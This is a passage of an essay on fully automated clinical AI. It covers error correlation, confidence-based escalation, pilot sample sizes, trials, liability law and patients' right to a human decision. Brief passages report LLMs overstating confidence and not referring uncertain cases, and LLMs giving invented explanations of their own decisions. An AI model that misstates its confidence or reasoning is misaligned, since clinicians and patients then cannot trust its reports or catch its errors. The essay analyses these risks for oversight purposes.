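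Correlated error also makes second opinions less useful. When one doctor wrongly sends a patient home, another may make the right diagnosis, but if an AI made the mistake, a second clinic that uses the same AI will probably repeat it. Two doctors differ more than two copies of a model do, though their errors are partly correlated because doctors share textbooks and habits. For example, doctors in general put too much weight on chest pain.

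The pandemic showed how one event can affect a model at many hospitals at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, tracked the first Epic model as COVID-19 arrived. Within weeks, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. Some of the increase was reasonable, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it shows that alerts rose across the hospitals together but not whether errors did.

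Supporters of automation reasonably reply that developers can also find and correct a software fault everywhere at once. A doctor who sees an unusual reaction to a drug once in ten years may never connect it with the drug. A company with records from 1,000 clinics might see 20 such reactions in a month, change the software overnight and prevent the next one in every clinic. Retraining 1,000 doctors would take years, and some would forget what they had been taught.

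Corrections don't always spread this quickly. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using it, but more than 100 still used the first version, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. A company that runs its AI as an online service can replace it for everyone immediately, but a bad update would reach everyone just as fast. Releasing each update to a few clinics first would limit the damage, but the other clinics would have the old fault for longer.

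### Escalation and confidence thresholds

The main safeguard against all these failures is escalation. The AI estimates how likely it is to be right about each case, decides the case if that estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise passes it to a clinician. Raising the threshold leaves the AI with fewer and easier cases, so its accuracy on those cases should rise. The figures in this table are invented.

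| Confidence needed | Cases the AI decides | Its errors | Its accuracy on those cases | Cases for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 0 |
| 80% | 700 | 28 | 96% | 300 |
| 95% | 400 | 6 | 98.5% | 600 |
| 99% | 200 | 2 | 99% | 800 |

A developer can therefore make an AI look very accurate by having it decide very few cases. At the highest threshold, clinicians still handle 800 of the 1,000 patients, including nearly all the difficult ones.

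The scheme works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose ten more patients arrive with both pneumonia and asthma, and the AI is 99.5% confident that each can safely go home. (Caruana's pneumonia model would have made this kind of mistake.) The AI is wrong about all ten, but its confidence is above every threshold in the table. With these patients included, it makes 16 errors in 410 cases at the 95% threshold (96.1% accuracy) and 12 errors in 210 cases at the 99% threshold (94.3% accuracy). Raising the threshold lowers accuracy on the cases the AI keeps, because it hands over many cases it would have got right but still decides all ten of these itself.

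LLMs may fail to recognize when a case needs a clinician. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which models that performed well overall often overstated their confidence or failed to refer uncertain cases to a clinician. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI is much worse at recognizing its limits than at diagnosing difficult cases. It compares a clinician on the loop to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. Developers could train AI to be more cautious, but Goodman and Morgan doubt that companies will have enough incentive to do so unless regulators require it.

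Some tests even discourage caution. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a benchmark that gave an AI agent zero whether it declined to answer or leaked a user's credit card details. A test of medical AI scored this way would give zero both for sending a patient to a doctor and for giving the wrong drug.

Hospitals can add rules that don't depend on the AI's confidence. They might send every patient on a blood thinner to a clinician, or stop the AI from acting if a required blood test is missing. Such rules work well for dangers that somebody has thought of. To find other dangers, a hospital can take a random sample of the cases in which the AI is most confident and have clinicians decide them without seeing its answers. This is the only way to find confident errors before they cause visible harm, but the sample has to be large if such errors are rare.

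Even when an AI successfully escalates a case to a clinician, care can go wrong if its summary leaves out the important symptom. Goodman and Morgan note that handing over a patient is one of the riskiest moments in health care, and that researchers don't yet know how much an AI should tell the doctor who takes over.

### How many clean cases are enough?

If a pilot ends without a serious injury, the true injury rate could still be well above zero. Suppose the chance of a serious injury is *p* in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5%:

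*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for studies of more than 30 people. The result is an upper limit with 95% confidence, so the real rate may be much lower.

| Cases with no serious injury | Upper limit on the injury rate |
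|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Drug researchers plan studies this way. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers calculated that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients given a painkiller would make them 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 in 1,000.

Small pilots of automated decisions can therefore rule out only high rates of serious injury. Utah's threshold is 250 prescriptions in each drug group. Even if none of them caused a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, renewing 100,000 prescriptions would seriously injure 1,200 people. What doctors already know about the drugs gives good reason to expect renewals to be far safer than this upper limit, but the 250 cases alone could not show that.

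If one injury occurs in *n* cases, the upper limit on the injury rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes around 47,000 cases instead of the 30,000 needed with no injuries.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed every injury. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and for how long. If researchers detect only half of the injuries, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

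A large test can still include too few patients from some groups to show that the AI is safe for them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies to subgroups too. If 300 of the 30,000 patients have failing kidneys and none of them is injured, that shows only that the injury rate for such patients is probably below 1%. And 30,000 cases from one hospital are weak evidence about a hospital with different patients.

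Strictly speaking, the count restarts with each new version of the AI, so a developer that updates an LLM every three months may never collect 30,000 cases on one version. The developer can argue that the new version behaves like the old one, but it needs evidence, such as a comparison of the two on the same cases.

Pilot programs can produce evidence faster by counting near misses. While doctors review every AI decision, they can record each one that would have seriously injured the patient if nobody had stopped it. Near misses are a better measure of the AI than injuries, which at that stage reflect the work of the AI and the doctors together. But this method works only if the doctors recognize the dangerous decisions, and automation bias makes that less likely.

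### Shadow running, trials and surveillance

In shadow running, the AI processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its output. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow run of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases in London. The researchers had set the AI's threshold using scans from 2016. About two weeks in, they found that it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They changed the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The mistake led to no unnecessary tests.

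Shadow running is a good way to test whether an AI works with a hospital's own patients and equipment, but it can't show what would happen if the AI made the decisions. If the AI would have sent a patient home but the doctor admitted and treated her, nobody can be sure how she would have done at home. Patients might also answer questions differently if they knew that no doctor would read the answers.

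A randomized trial can answer that question by assigning some patients to the AI and others to usual care. The results can differ from what accuracy figures suggest. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used sepsis alerts, though many alert systems are often wrong. Clinicians could ignore the false alarms and act on the true ones, although hospitals that adopted alerts may also have improved in other ways. An AI that treated every patient it flagged could be just as accurate but have much worse results.

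Trials are usually too small to detect rare harm. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* found six randomized trials of sepsis alerts, each with 142 to 1,123 patients. Suppose doctors make a fatal error in 1 of every 10,000 decisions and an AI makes one in 2 of every 10,000. A trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial of a few thousand patients could show that the AI controls blood pressure better, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the AI doubles the risk of a fatal error.

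Only surveillance after launch is likely to cover enough patients. It can't rely on voluntary reports, because nobody knows how many injuries go unreported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a drug's side effects are. A health system would instead have to follow everyone whose care the AI decided, including those it sent home, and link the AI's decisions to hospital and death records.

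A health system would also need a comparison group to tell whether the AI was causing deaths. Some people on blood thinners die of bleeding no matter who renews their prescriptions, so a death after an automated renewal may have nothing to do with the AI. The health system could introduce the AI in some randomly chosen clinics before others and compare death rates between the two groups. It would still learn about a rare lethal error only after people had died from it, and the number of deaths before then would depend on how many clinics started at once.

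## Who answers for harm when no clinician decided?

If an AI renews the wrong prescription and a patient dies, her family may want an explanation, somebody to blame, and compensation. People call all of these accountability. When a doctor makes a fatal mistake, the family can look to that doctor for all three, although an insurer normally pays. They may have to seek each from different people if no clinician reviewed the case, and may find nobody to blame.

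### What someone else can take over from a clinician

Compensation is the easiest to take over. Money from a software company helps the family as much as money from a doctor's insurer.

A company or hospital can also explain the decision in a clinician's place, but only if it keeps the right records. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, argues that neither a hospital nor a court can establish the cause of an injury without knowing which version of the model ran, what it recommended and how uncertain it was. The EU's AI Act will eventually require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). That minimum is short, since an injured patient may take years to sue. The records also matter because an LLM can give a plausible reason for its decision that had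 nothing to do with how it made the decision.

Nobody can take over blame by contract. An engineer who hid a known fault is to blame no matter who pays. A regulator can protect future patients by switching off a dangerous AI, but the software doesn't suffer for what it did. A family that wants someone to feel remorse will have to find a person who did something wrong, and there may not be one.

### The responsibility gap

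A responsibility gap occurs when harm is done but nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, he argued, the maker or the user knows the rules it follows and can fairly answer for the results. A learning machine gets its rules from data and may change them in use, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. He thought society had to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

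When an LLM's decision harms a patient, it might be hard to name anyone who acted badly. Suppose an LLM interviews a man who takes a blood thinner and has noticed black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. He also takes iron tablets, which can turn stools black harmlessly. The LLM attributes the colour to the iron and renews the blood thinner, and he bleeds to death. The developer never wrote a rule about iron tablets and had tested the LLM on thousands of cases. The clinic had run it in shadow mode for months, and the man answered every question honestly. A defibrillator that follows fixed rules doesn't create this problem, because its engineers know how it will classify a given trace.

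Today's medical LLMs usually don't keep learning from the patients they treat, so developers have more control than Matthias imagined, though they still can't predict every answer.

One reply to Matthias is that the people who chose to use the system remain responsible. They couldn't foresee a particular death, but they knew some errors would happen. If a clinic automates 100,000 prescription renewals and expects one fatal error in every 50,000, it has accepted about two deaths.

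This is a good reason for the clinic to answer to the families, but it doesn't show that anyone there deserves blame. If doctors would have caused four deaths in the same 100,000 renewals, the clinic made the right choice. Medicine already has deaths that are no one's fault, as when a surgeon does everything properly and the patient still dies. If the clinic never checked the error rate, its managers do deserve blame, so there is no gap in responsibility.

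Another reply is that someone can accept responsibility in advance. In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a sufficiently senior person do this for whatever a military robot did. A hospital's chief medical officer could do the same for an AI. Families would know whom to turn to, and the officer would have a strong reason to insist on good testing. But agreeing to take the blame for an unforeseeable death doesn't make someone guilty of it. The arrangement works better as a promise to investigate, apologize and pay compensation.

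A more common problem may be that many people each contributed a little to the harm. Cognizant notes that an AI's output depends on its developers, the suppliers of its data, the hospital's IT staff and the settings they chose, among others. Some of these people may well deserve blame, but the family can't tell which.

### The moral crumple zone

When nobody is clearly at fault, the blame may fall on whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to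 fly by hand in confusing conditions. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them unprepared.

A doctor who has 30 seconds to approve each AI renewal is in a similar position. Medical Protection, a British organization that defends doctors, warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink". *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) explains that a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI is an obvious target for a lawsuit, and so is one who rejects good advice. *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, a Bizcommunity article on malpractice cover, warns doctors that they are liable for any AI conclusion they sign off on.

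In *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, Aiersilan (2026) proposes treating the AI and the physician as a single unit responsible for the diagnosis. But nobody can sue such a unit, so a court would still have to decide how much the physician and the developer each owe.

Elish's idea counts as much against token oversight as against autonomy, because the doctor's signature attracts the blame. According to Sermo's *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, courts tend to focus on the product if no physician was involved and on the doctor's judgement if one was. A vendor may therefore want a doctor's signature on every decision for its own protection, even if the doctor never catches an error and the patient doesn't benefit.

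Even when no clinician signs off on an AI's decision, people could still blame someone who didn't make it, such as the doctor who audits 5% of prescription renewals, the pharmacist who handed over the pills, or the patient who forgot to mention a symptom. A hospital that wants a clinician to answer for an AI's decisions has to give that clinician the time, the information and the power to stop them.

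### How prescribers would divide responsibility

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 American clinicians authorized to prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians. They described four versions of a case in which an AI issues a new prescription and the patient then has a serious reaction. In two, the AI acted without telling a clinician. In the other two, it escalated the case to a clinician, who agreed with it and wrote down why. Within each pair, the AI was confident in one version and unsure in the other. The clinicians rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5: the developer, the regulator, the health system, the patient's clinician and the patient.

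On average, respondents rated the three organizations as more responsible than the two individuals in every version. The difference was smallest when an unsure AI had escalated the case and the clinician had approved the prescription anyway. But the individuals' average includes the patient, whom respondents always held least responsible, so the comparison doesn't show that they thought the organizations more responsible than the clinician.

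The AI's confidence also affected the ratings. When the AI hadn't escalated, respondents held the developer 0.29 points more responsible if the AI had been confident than if it had been unsure. When it had escalated, they held the clinician slightly less responsible, by 0.16 points, if the AI had been confident.

LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians will accept more liability if an AI shows them how uncertain it is and lets them decide. Their evidence is weak. They found a difference of only 0.16 points on a six-point scale, and they asked respondents who was responsible for an injury, not who should pay for it. Most respondents also came from a single university-affiliated hospital system.

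The clinicians surveyed gave the patient a low responsibility rating even though the survey stated that the patient had consented to the AI. They evidently didn't think that consent makes patients responsible for what an AI does to them.

Few respondents wanted autonomous prescribing. No more than 5% supported letting AI refill high-risk drugs without a clinician's approval. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refilling low-risk drugs for patients without complex medical problems. About two-thirds would require a prescribing AI to pass cases to a clinician when its confidence was low. In their written comments, clinicians worried most that they would be liable for the AI's mistakes. One would never use AI if clinicians bore any responsibility for its errors, and another wanted extra pay for accepting that responsibility.

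### One wrong renewal in court

Suppose a 74-year-old woman takes the blood thinner rivaroxaban because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. Her clinic uses an AI that renews prescriptions by itself. Last month, a hospital blood test showed that her kidneys were clearing the drug more slowly, so her dose should fall from 20 mg a day to 15 mg. Nobody told her, and the AI can't see the hospital's results. She reports feeling well, and the AI renews the 20 mg dose for 90 days. Three weeks later, bleeding in her brain leaves her unable to speak.

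In the United States she could bring three kinds of claim, though the details vary between states.

The first possible claim is malpractice by a clinician. She must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and injured her as a result, and she will normally need another doctor to testify. But no clinician reviewed the renewal. If the prescription carries a doctor's name, that doctor may never have had contact with her, and a court might find no duty of care. Utah's promise to the named prescribers in its pilot covers professional discipline, not lawsuits. Her best malpractice claim may be against the hospital doctor who saw the kidney result and told nobody.

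She could also sue the clinic for negligence. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence, but this won't help her if no employee was negligent, because the law doesn't treat software as an employee. She would then have to show that the clinic itself was careless, for instance by failing to connect the AI to the hospital's results when a reasonable clinic would have. Most of the evidence about how the clinic chose and tested the AI is in the clinic's own files.

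The third claim is product liability against the developer. She would have to prove that the product was defective, but not always that the developer was careless. American courts disagree on whether software is a product, and McCarty (2026) notes in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* that software sold as a service has typically faced less liability. If the court treats the AI as a product, she must usually point to a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used. That would be easy here, since the developer could have made the AI refuse to renew rivaroxaban without a recent kidney test.

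An injured patient might also argue that the developer failed to warn her. The maker of a prescription drug can usually meet the duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient. When there is no doctor, the developer may have to warn patients directly, in words they understand.

| Claim | Whom she sues | What she must prove, besides injury and cause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
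| Malpractice | A clinician | The clinician owed her a duty and gave substandard care | No clinician reviewed the renewal |
| Negligence | The clinic | A reasonable clinic would have chosen, set up or monitored the AI differently | The clinic holds the evidence |
| Product liability | The developer | The AI is a product and was defective | The legal status of software; finding a safer design |

She has to prove causation in all three claims, which can be hard. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 patients like her would have a serious bleed on the right dose and 15 in 1,000 on the wrong one (the figures are invented). The wrong dose caused only five of those 15 bleeds, so the chance that it caused hers is one in three. A civil court normally requires a probability above one half. On the statistics alone she would lose every claim, even though everyone agrees that the dose was wrong. She would need other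 evidence, such as a blood sample showing far too much of the drug on the day of the bleed.

Patients injured by a very accurate AI could find it harder to win compensation than patients injured by doctors, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the AI had the kidney result but overlooked it, as it does in one of every 10,000 such renewals, while doctors overlook it in one of every 2,000. A doctor who made this mistake would probably be negligent, however good the doctor's record. But if nobody knows how to build a better AI, a court may decide that the product isn't defective.

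A no-fault scheme could solve this by paying injured patients whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand already compensates many injuries from medical treatment this way. If an AI prevents 40 of 50 harmful mistakes, some of the savings could compensate patients harmed by the other ten.

### Developers and insurers

The AMA doesn't want AI to decide alone, but its policy, as quoted in Nashville Medical News, is that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and "must accept this liability". If an organization requires clinicians to use an AI, the AMA wants that organization to bear the liability.

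The AMA reasons that liability should fall on whoever knows the risks best and can do most to reduce them. In the rivaroxaban case, that would be the developer if it forgot to require a kidney test, but the clinic if it had switched that requirement off. The AMA's October 2026 framework for AI that performs clinical functions would allow for this, because it bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

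The AMA followed this with a brief on liability on 29 October. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives physicians, developers and health care organizations distinct responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA is also targeting indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, one party agrees to cover the other's legal losses, so a small clinic could have to pay for a fault in a large company's software.

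In November, the AMA's delegates went further. They want the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective AI product injures a patient, and they want laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* that the AMA is now calling for federal and state legislation.

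Protecting physicians from liability when they reject an AI's advice would make it easier for them to act on their own judgement, but it could also leave harmed patients without compensation. Suppose an AI correctly advises testing a man for a heart attack, the doctor refuses, and the man dies. The developer isn't liable because the AI's advice was correct, so if the doctor is protected too, the man's family can't recover damages from either. The protection should therefore cover only reasonable refusals.

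At least one developer, LumineticsCore's maker Digital Diagnostics, already accepts liability voluntarily, and its founder, Michael Abramoff, welcomed the AMA's policy. This is good evidence that a company can sell autonomous medical AI on these terms. But the promise exposes a company to less liability in eye screening, where the next year's test may catch a miss, than it would in prescribing. A company that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs could injure people in many more ways, some of them fatal.

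A developer's promise is also worthless if the developer can't pay. Insurance can reduce that risk, and Doctronic says it has bought a malpractice policy that covers its AI's decisions the way an ordinary policy covers a doctor's. But an AI can make the same mistake with many patients at once, so it may need far more cover than a doctor. American doctors commonly have cover of $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. With those limits, the policies of 100 doctors who each injured one patient could pay up to $100 million, while a single policy would pay only $3 million if one faulty update injured 100 patients. Insurers also set prices largely from past claims, and there are very few for autonomous AI.

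### European and British law

The woman on rivaroxaban would have a better chance of winning a claim against the developer in the European Union. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software that a company runs online. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older software stays under the previous 1985 rules unless an update changes it substantially.

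Under the new directive, she must show that the AI was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but she doesn't have to show that a better design was possible. She may therefore have a claim even if nobody can fix the fault that made the AI overlook her kidney result. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it too difficult for her to prove that the AI was defective or that the defect caused her injury, the court can presume either one once she shows that it is likely. The developer then has to prove otherwise. It can't use its terms of service to avoid liability, but in many countries it can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

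The directive helps her less if the clinic was at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's carelessness led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims against clinics depend on each country's law. A survey by the World Health Organization's European office, cited in the Becker's article, found that fewer than one in ten countries in its region had standards for who is liable when an AI makes a mistake.

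Britain has left the EU, so the new directive doesn't apply in England. Courts there have held that software by itself is not a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, though Phillips notes the question isn't entirely settled. A panel of legal experts, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, thinks the act would cover AI inside a physical product such as a smart fridge. On that view, an AI built into an insulin pump might fall under the act, while one that renews prescriptions on a website would not.

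Medical Protection wants the government to classify AI systems as products so that developers share the liability. In one of its examples, an AI wrongly recommends raising a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds so badly that he needs surgery and intensive care. Medical Protection warns that the doctor could be fully liable under current law, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026). The body that handles negligence claims against NHS hospitals in England is preparing guidance on liability for AI.

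### Proposals in the US Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed changes, but none of them is law:

- The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would apply product liability principles to AI.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March 2026 would let people sue AI developers for negligence, for breach of warranty, or under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, adds that a company using an AI would count as its developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it. Contracts could not unreasonably limit liability.
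- A House Democrat's draft from 7 October would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework the same day that also calls for accountability for harm from AI.
- Senator Bill Cassidy's PATIENT AI Act, a discussion draft from 29 October, is specifically about health care. It would not decide who is liable. It would require a public meeting to recommend how to divide liability among clinicians, hospitals, insurers, developers and others, as Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) explains.

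Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of 2026, so someone else would have to take up his draft. Democrats will control Congress from January, and some plan to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful AI outputs, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape*.

States are passing laws on clinical AI before Congress does. California's will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, answer for it (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026, *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*). A clinic therefore has a reason to check whether a system that renews rivaroxaban can access a hospital's kidney results before buying it.

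## Should people be entitled to a human decision?

A patient could object to an AI's decision even if the AI made fewer mistakes than a doctor and its developer had promised to pay for any injury. She might want a treatment that suits her priorities, a reason she can argue with, or a person to make the decision. Only the last clearly requires a clinician to decide.

### Whose values choose the treatment?

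Suppose a 70-year-old woman has an incurable cancer. Strong chemotherapy would probably give her 14 months, much of it spent exhausted and sick. A gentler treatment would probably give her 10 months of feeling fairly well (the figures are invented). Medical facts alone can't settle which is better. If *w* is how much a month on chemotherapy is worth to her compared with a month on the gentler treatment, chemotherapy is better for her only if:

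*14w > 10, so w > 0.71*

If a month on chemotherapy is worth half a good month to her (*w* = 0.5), the 14 months it gives her are worth seven good ones, and she should choose the gentler treatment. A man with the same cancer who would endure almost anything to live longer might have a *w* of 0.9, which makes chemotherapy worth 12.6 good months to him. Software that ranks treatments by survival in effect sets *w* to 1 for everybody.

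The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objected in 2019 to how Watson for Oncology, an IBM system, ranked cancer treatments for doctors. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, it ranked them by how much they extended patients' lives, not by their quality of life. Doctors could still ask patients what they wanted, but only after the system had ranked the treatments. McDougall thought the patient's values should drive the ranking from the start. She also worried that doctors and patients would mistake the top-ranked treatment for the medically correct answer and not notice that the ranking contained a value judgement.

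Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that software like Watson could take patients' preferences into account, and probably better than an overworked oncologist. He added that doctors, too, can steer patients by how they present the options. McDougall had already called for software that adapts to each patient's goals, and in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) she answered that she saw opportunities as well as risks. So both think that software could respect a patient's values if its developers designed it to.

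But Di Nucci was defending AI that gives advice. He thought handing over the decision itself could be problematic, and expected the clinician and patient to make it together. So his reply doesn't support fully automating a choice like this one.

It also takes more than a question on a form to find out what a patient wants. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a patient, Alice, who prefers a longer life to comfort, but only if chemotherapy would let her live to see her granddaughter. Software that asked her to choose between "longer life" and "comfort" would record the wrong preference, and even the formula above would fail, because it values every extra month equally. A good doctor would learn about the granddaughter by talking to Alice. An LLM that interviews patients might too, though the way it phrased the question could influence her answer.

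This argument supports letting the patient decide, not letting a doctor decide for her. A doctor who gives everyone the strongest chemotherapy imposes a value just as Watson did. If an AI explained both treatments accurately and the woman chose one, her values would determine the treatment without a clinician's involvement. Patients' values would also rarely change some life-critical decisions. Almost anyone in ventricular fibrillation would want the shock, except people who have refused resuscitation in advance.

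### Consent when nobody has reviewed the case

Patients normally consent to treatment after learning what it involves, its main risks and the alternatives. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that AI doesn't require a new paradigm of informed consent. That may be right, but informed consent requires some unusual disclosures when no clinician has reviewed the case. Many patients will assume that a doctor looked at their answers unless someone tells them otherwise.

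They also need to know what information the AI can't access. The woman whose clinic wrongly renewed her full dose of rivaroxaban might have mentioned her recent hospital blood test if she had known that the AI didn't have the result. A notice with only the words "we use AI in your care" wouldn't have prompted her to mention it.

The law is unclear about how much disclosure or human involvement a patient can demand. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* notes that patients' right to adequate information may or may not require health professionals to disclose AI's role in every step of a decision. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that NHS patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. But professionals decide how to process samples and which tests to run, so a patient may have no right to stop an AI from analysing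 her slides.

That distinction works if a doctor uses the analysis to recommend a treatment, because the patient can still refuse the treatment. But it doesn't protect her against a missed diagnosis. If software decides that her mole is harmless and discharges her, she has no treatment to refuse. She therefore needs to know before the test that a human might never look at the result. Even then, her consent means little if the only alternative is no care, as it may be for poorer patients.

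### Accuracy or an explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 against the common view that an AI should have to explain its decisions, noting that doctors often can't explain why their own treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilize mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. Doctors use both drugs because experience and trials show that the drugs work. London thinks regulators should treat AI similarly, by limiting each system to the specific tasks at which testing has proved it accurate, whether or not anyone can follow its reasoning.

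A convincing explanation can even lead doctors to harm patients. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually proved the theory wrong. London also points out that a doctor's judgement about an unusual patient can be as opaque as a neural network's output.

Demanding an explanation can harm patients if the explainable system is less accurate. Suppose an AI nobody can interpret finds 95 of 100 cancers, while a simpler model that anyone can follow finds 90. A hospital that insists on the simpler model will miss five more cancers. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Doctors might make better use of a model they understand, which could outweigh its lower accuracy, but not under end-to-end automation, where no doctor uses the output.

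London makes a stronger case that patients don't need to know how an AI works than that they don't need reasons for its recommendations. A psychiatrist who can't explain how lithium works can still tell a patient that she has bipolar disorder, that lithium prevents relapses in many people like her, and that it suits her because she fears another relapse more than the side effects. *AI and the need for justification* argues that patients need this kind of justification. Without it, even if a recommendation fits Alice's values, she can't tell that it does. A trial can show that chemotherapy extends life, but not whether she wants a longer life.

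Patients also need to know the reasons for a decision before they can challenge it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of the AI itself. They model this right on due process, the legal principle that people should get notice of a decision against them and a chance to answer it.

A patient whose record is wrong needs a way to challenge an AI's decision, however accurate the AI is on average. Suppose an AI refuses a man the best antibiotic because his record says he is allergic to penicillin, but the allergy belongs to another patient with a similar name. He needs to find out that the AI relied on the allergy, tell someone it is a mistake, and get a new decision, none of which requires him to understand the neural network. Running the same AI again on the same record would produce the same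 answer, so somebody has to be able to correct the record or overrule the AI. A list of the facts the AI had would be more useful to him than an LLM's explanation of its own reasoning, which might be invented.

### Refusing AI altogether

In 2020 the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should be able to keep AI out of their diagnosis and treatment planning, which goes further than a right to contest. They gave three reasons: doctors help patients form and act on their preferences, AI can be biased and opaque, and patients may reasonably worry about AI's long-term effects on health care.

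Patients may refuse treatment for any reason, so the third reason can't be dismissed just because it has nothing to do with the patient's own treatment. But someone who refuses AI usually still wants care, and is therefore asking for a doctor's time, which other patients also need. *The ethics of machine learning-based clinical decision support* warns that health systems could be strained if they had to offer both AI and its older equivalents. It also notes that patients generally have no right to an outdated procedure. If AI became clearly safer than doctors, a decision made by a doctor without AI might count as outdated.

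The burden of guaranteeing a human decision depends on how many people refuse the AI. Suppose an AI renews prescriptions for 10,000 patients, and each patient who refuses it needs 40 minutes of a doctor's time a year. If 2% refuse, they need about 133 hours a year, which a large clinic could easily provide. If 40% refuse, they need about 2,670 hours, more than one full-time doctor works in a year.

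*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, a 2026 paper, proposes a compromise. Clinicians should respect a refusal where this is safe and feasible, and should not punish the patient with worse care. They should explain the consequences, such as a slower review. But the institution does not have to maintain a complete parallel service without AI.

This is reasonable for the assistive AI that the paper discusses, because a patient who refuses it still has a clinician. But in a clinic with no clinicians, a patient who refuses the AI gets no care. A right to refuse fully automated care is worth having only if someone keeps a service with human clinicians running, even a small and slow one. For now, the case for requiring such a service is strong, because nobody has shown that an LLM working alone is safer than a doctor. That case would weaken if good trials showed a large advantage for AI and many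 patients still refused it.

### Is a human decision the right thing to demand?

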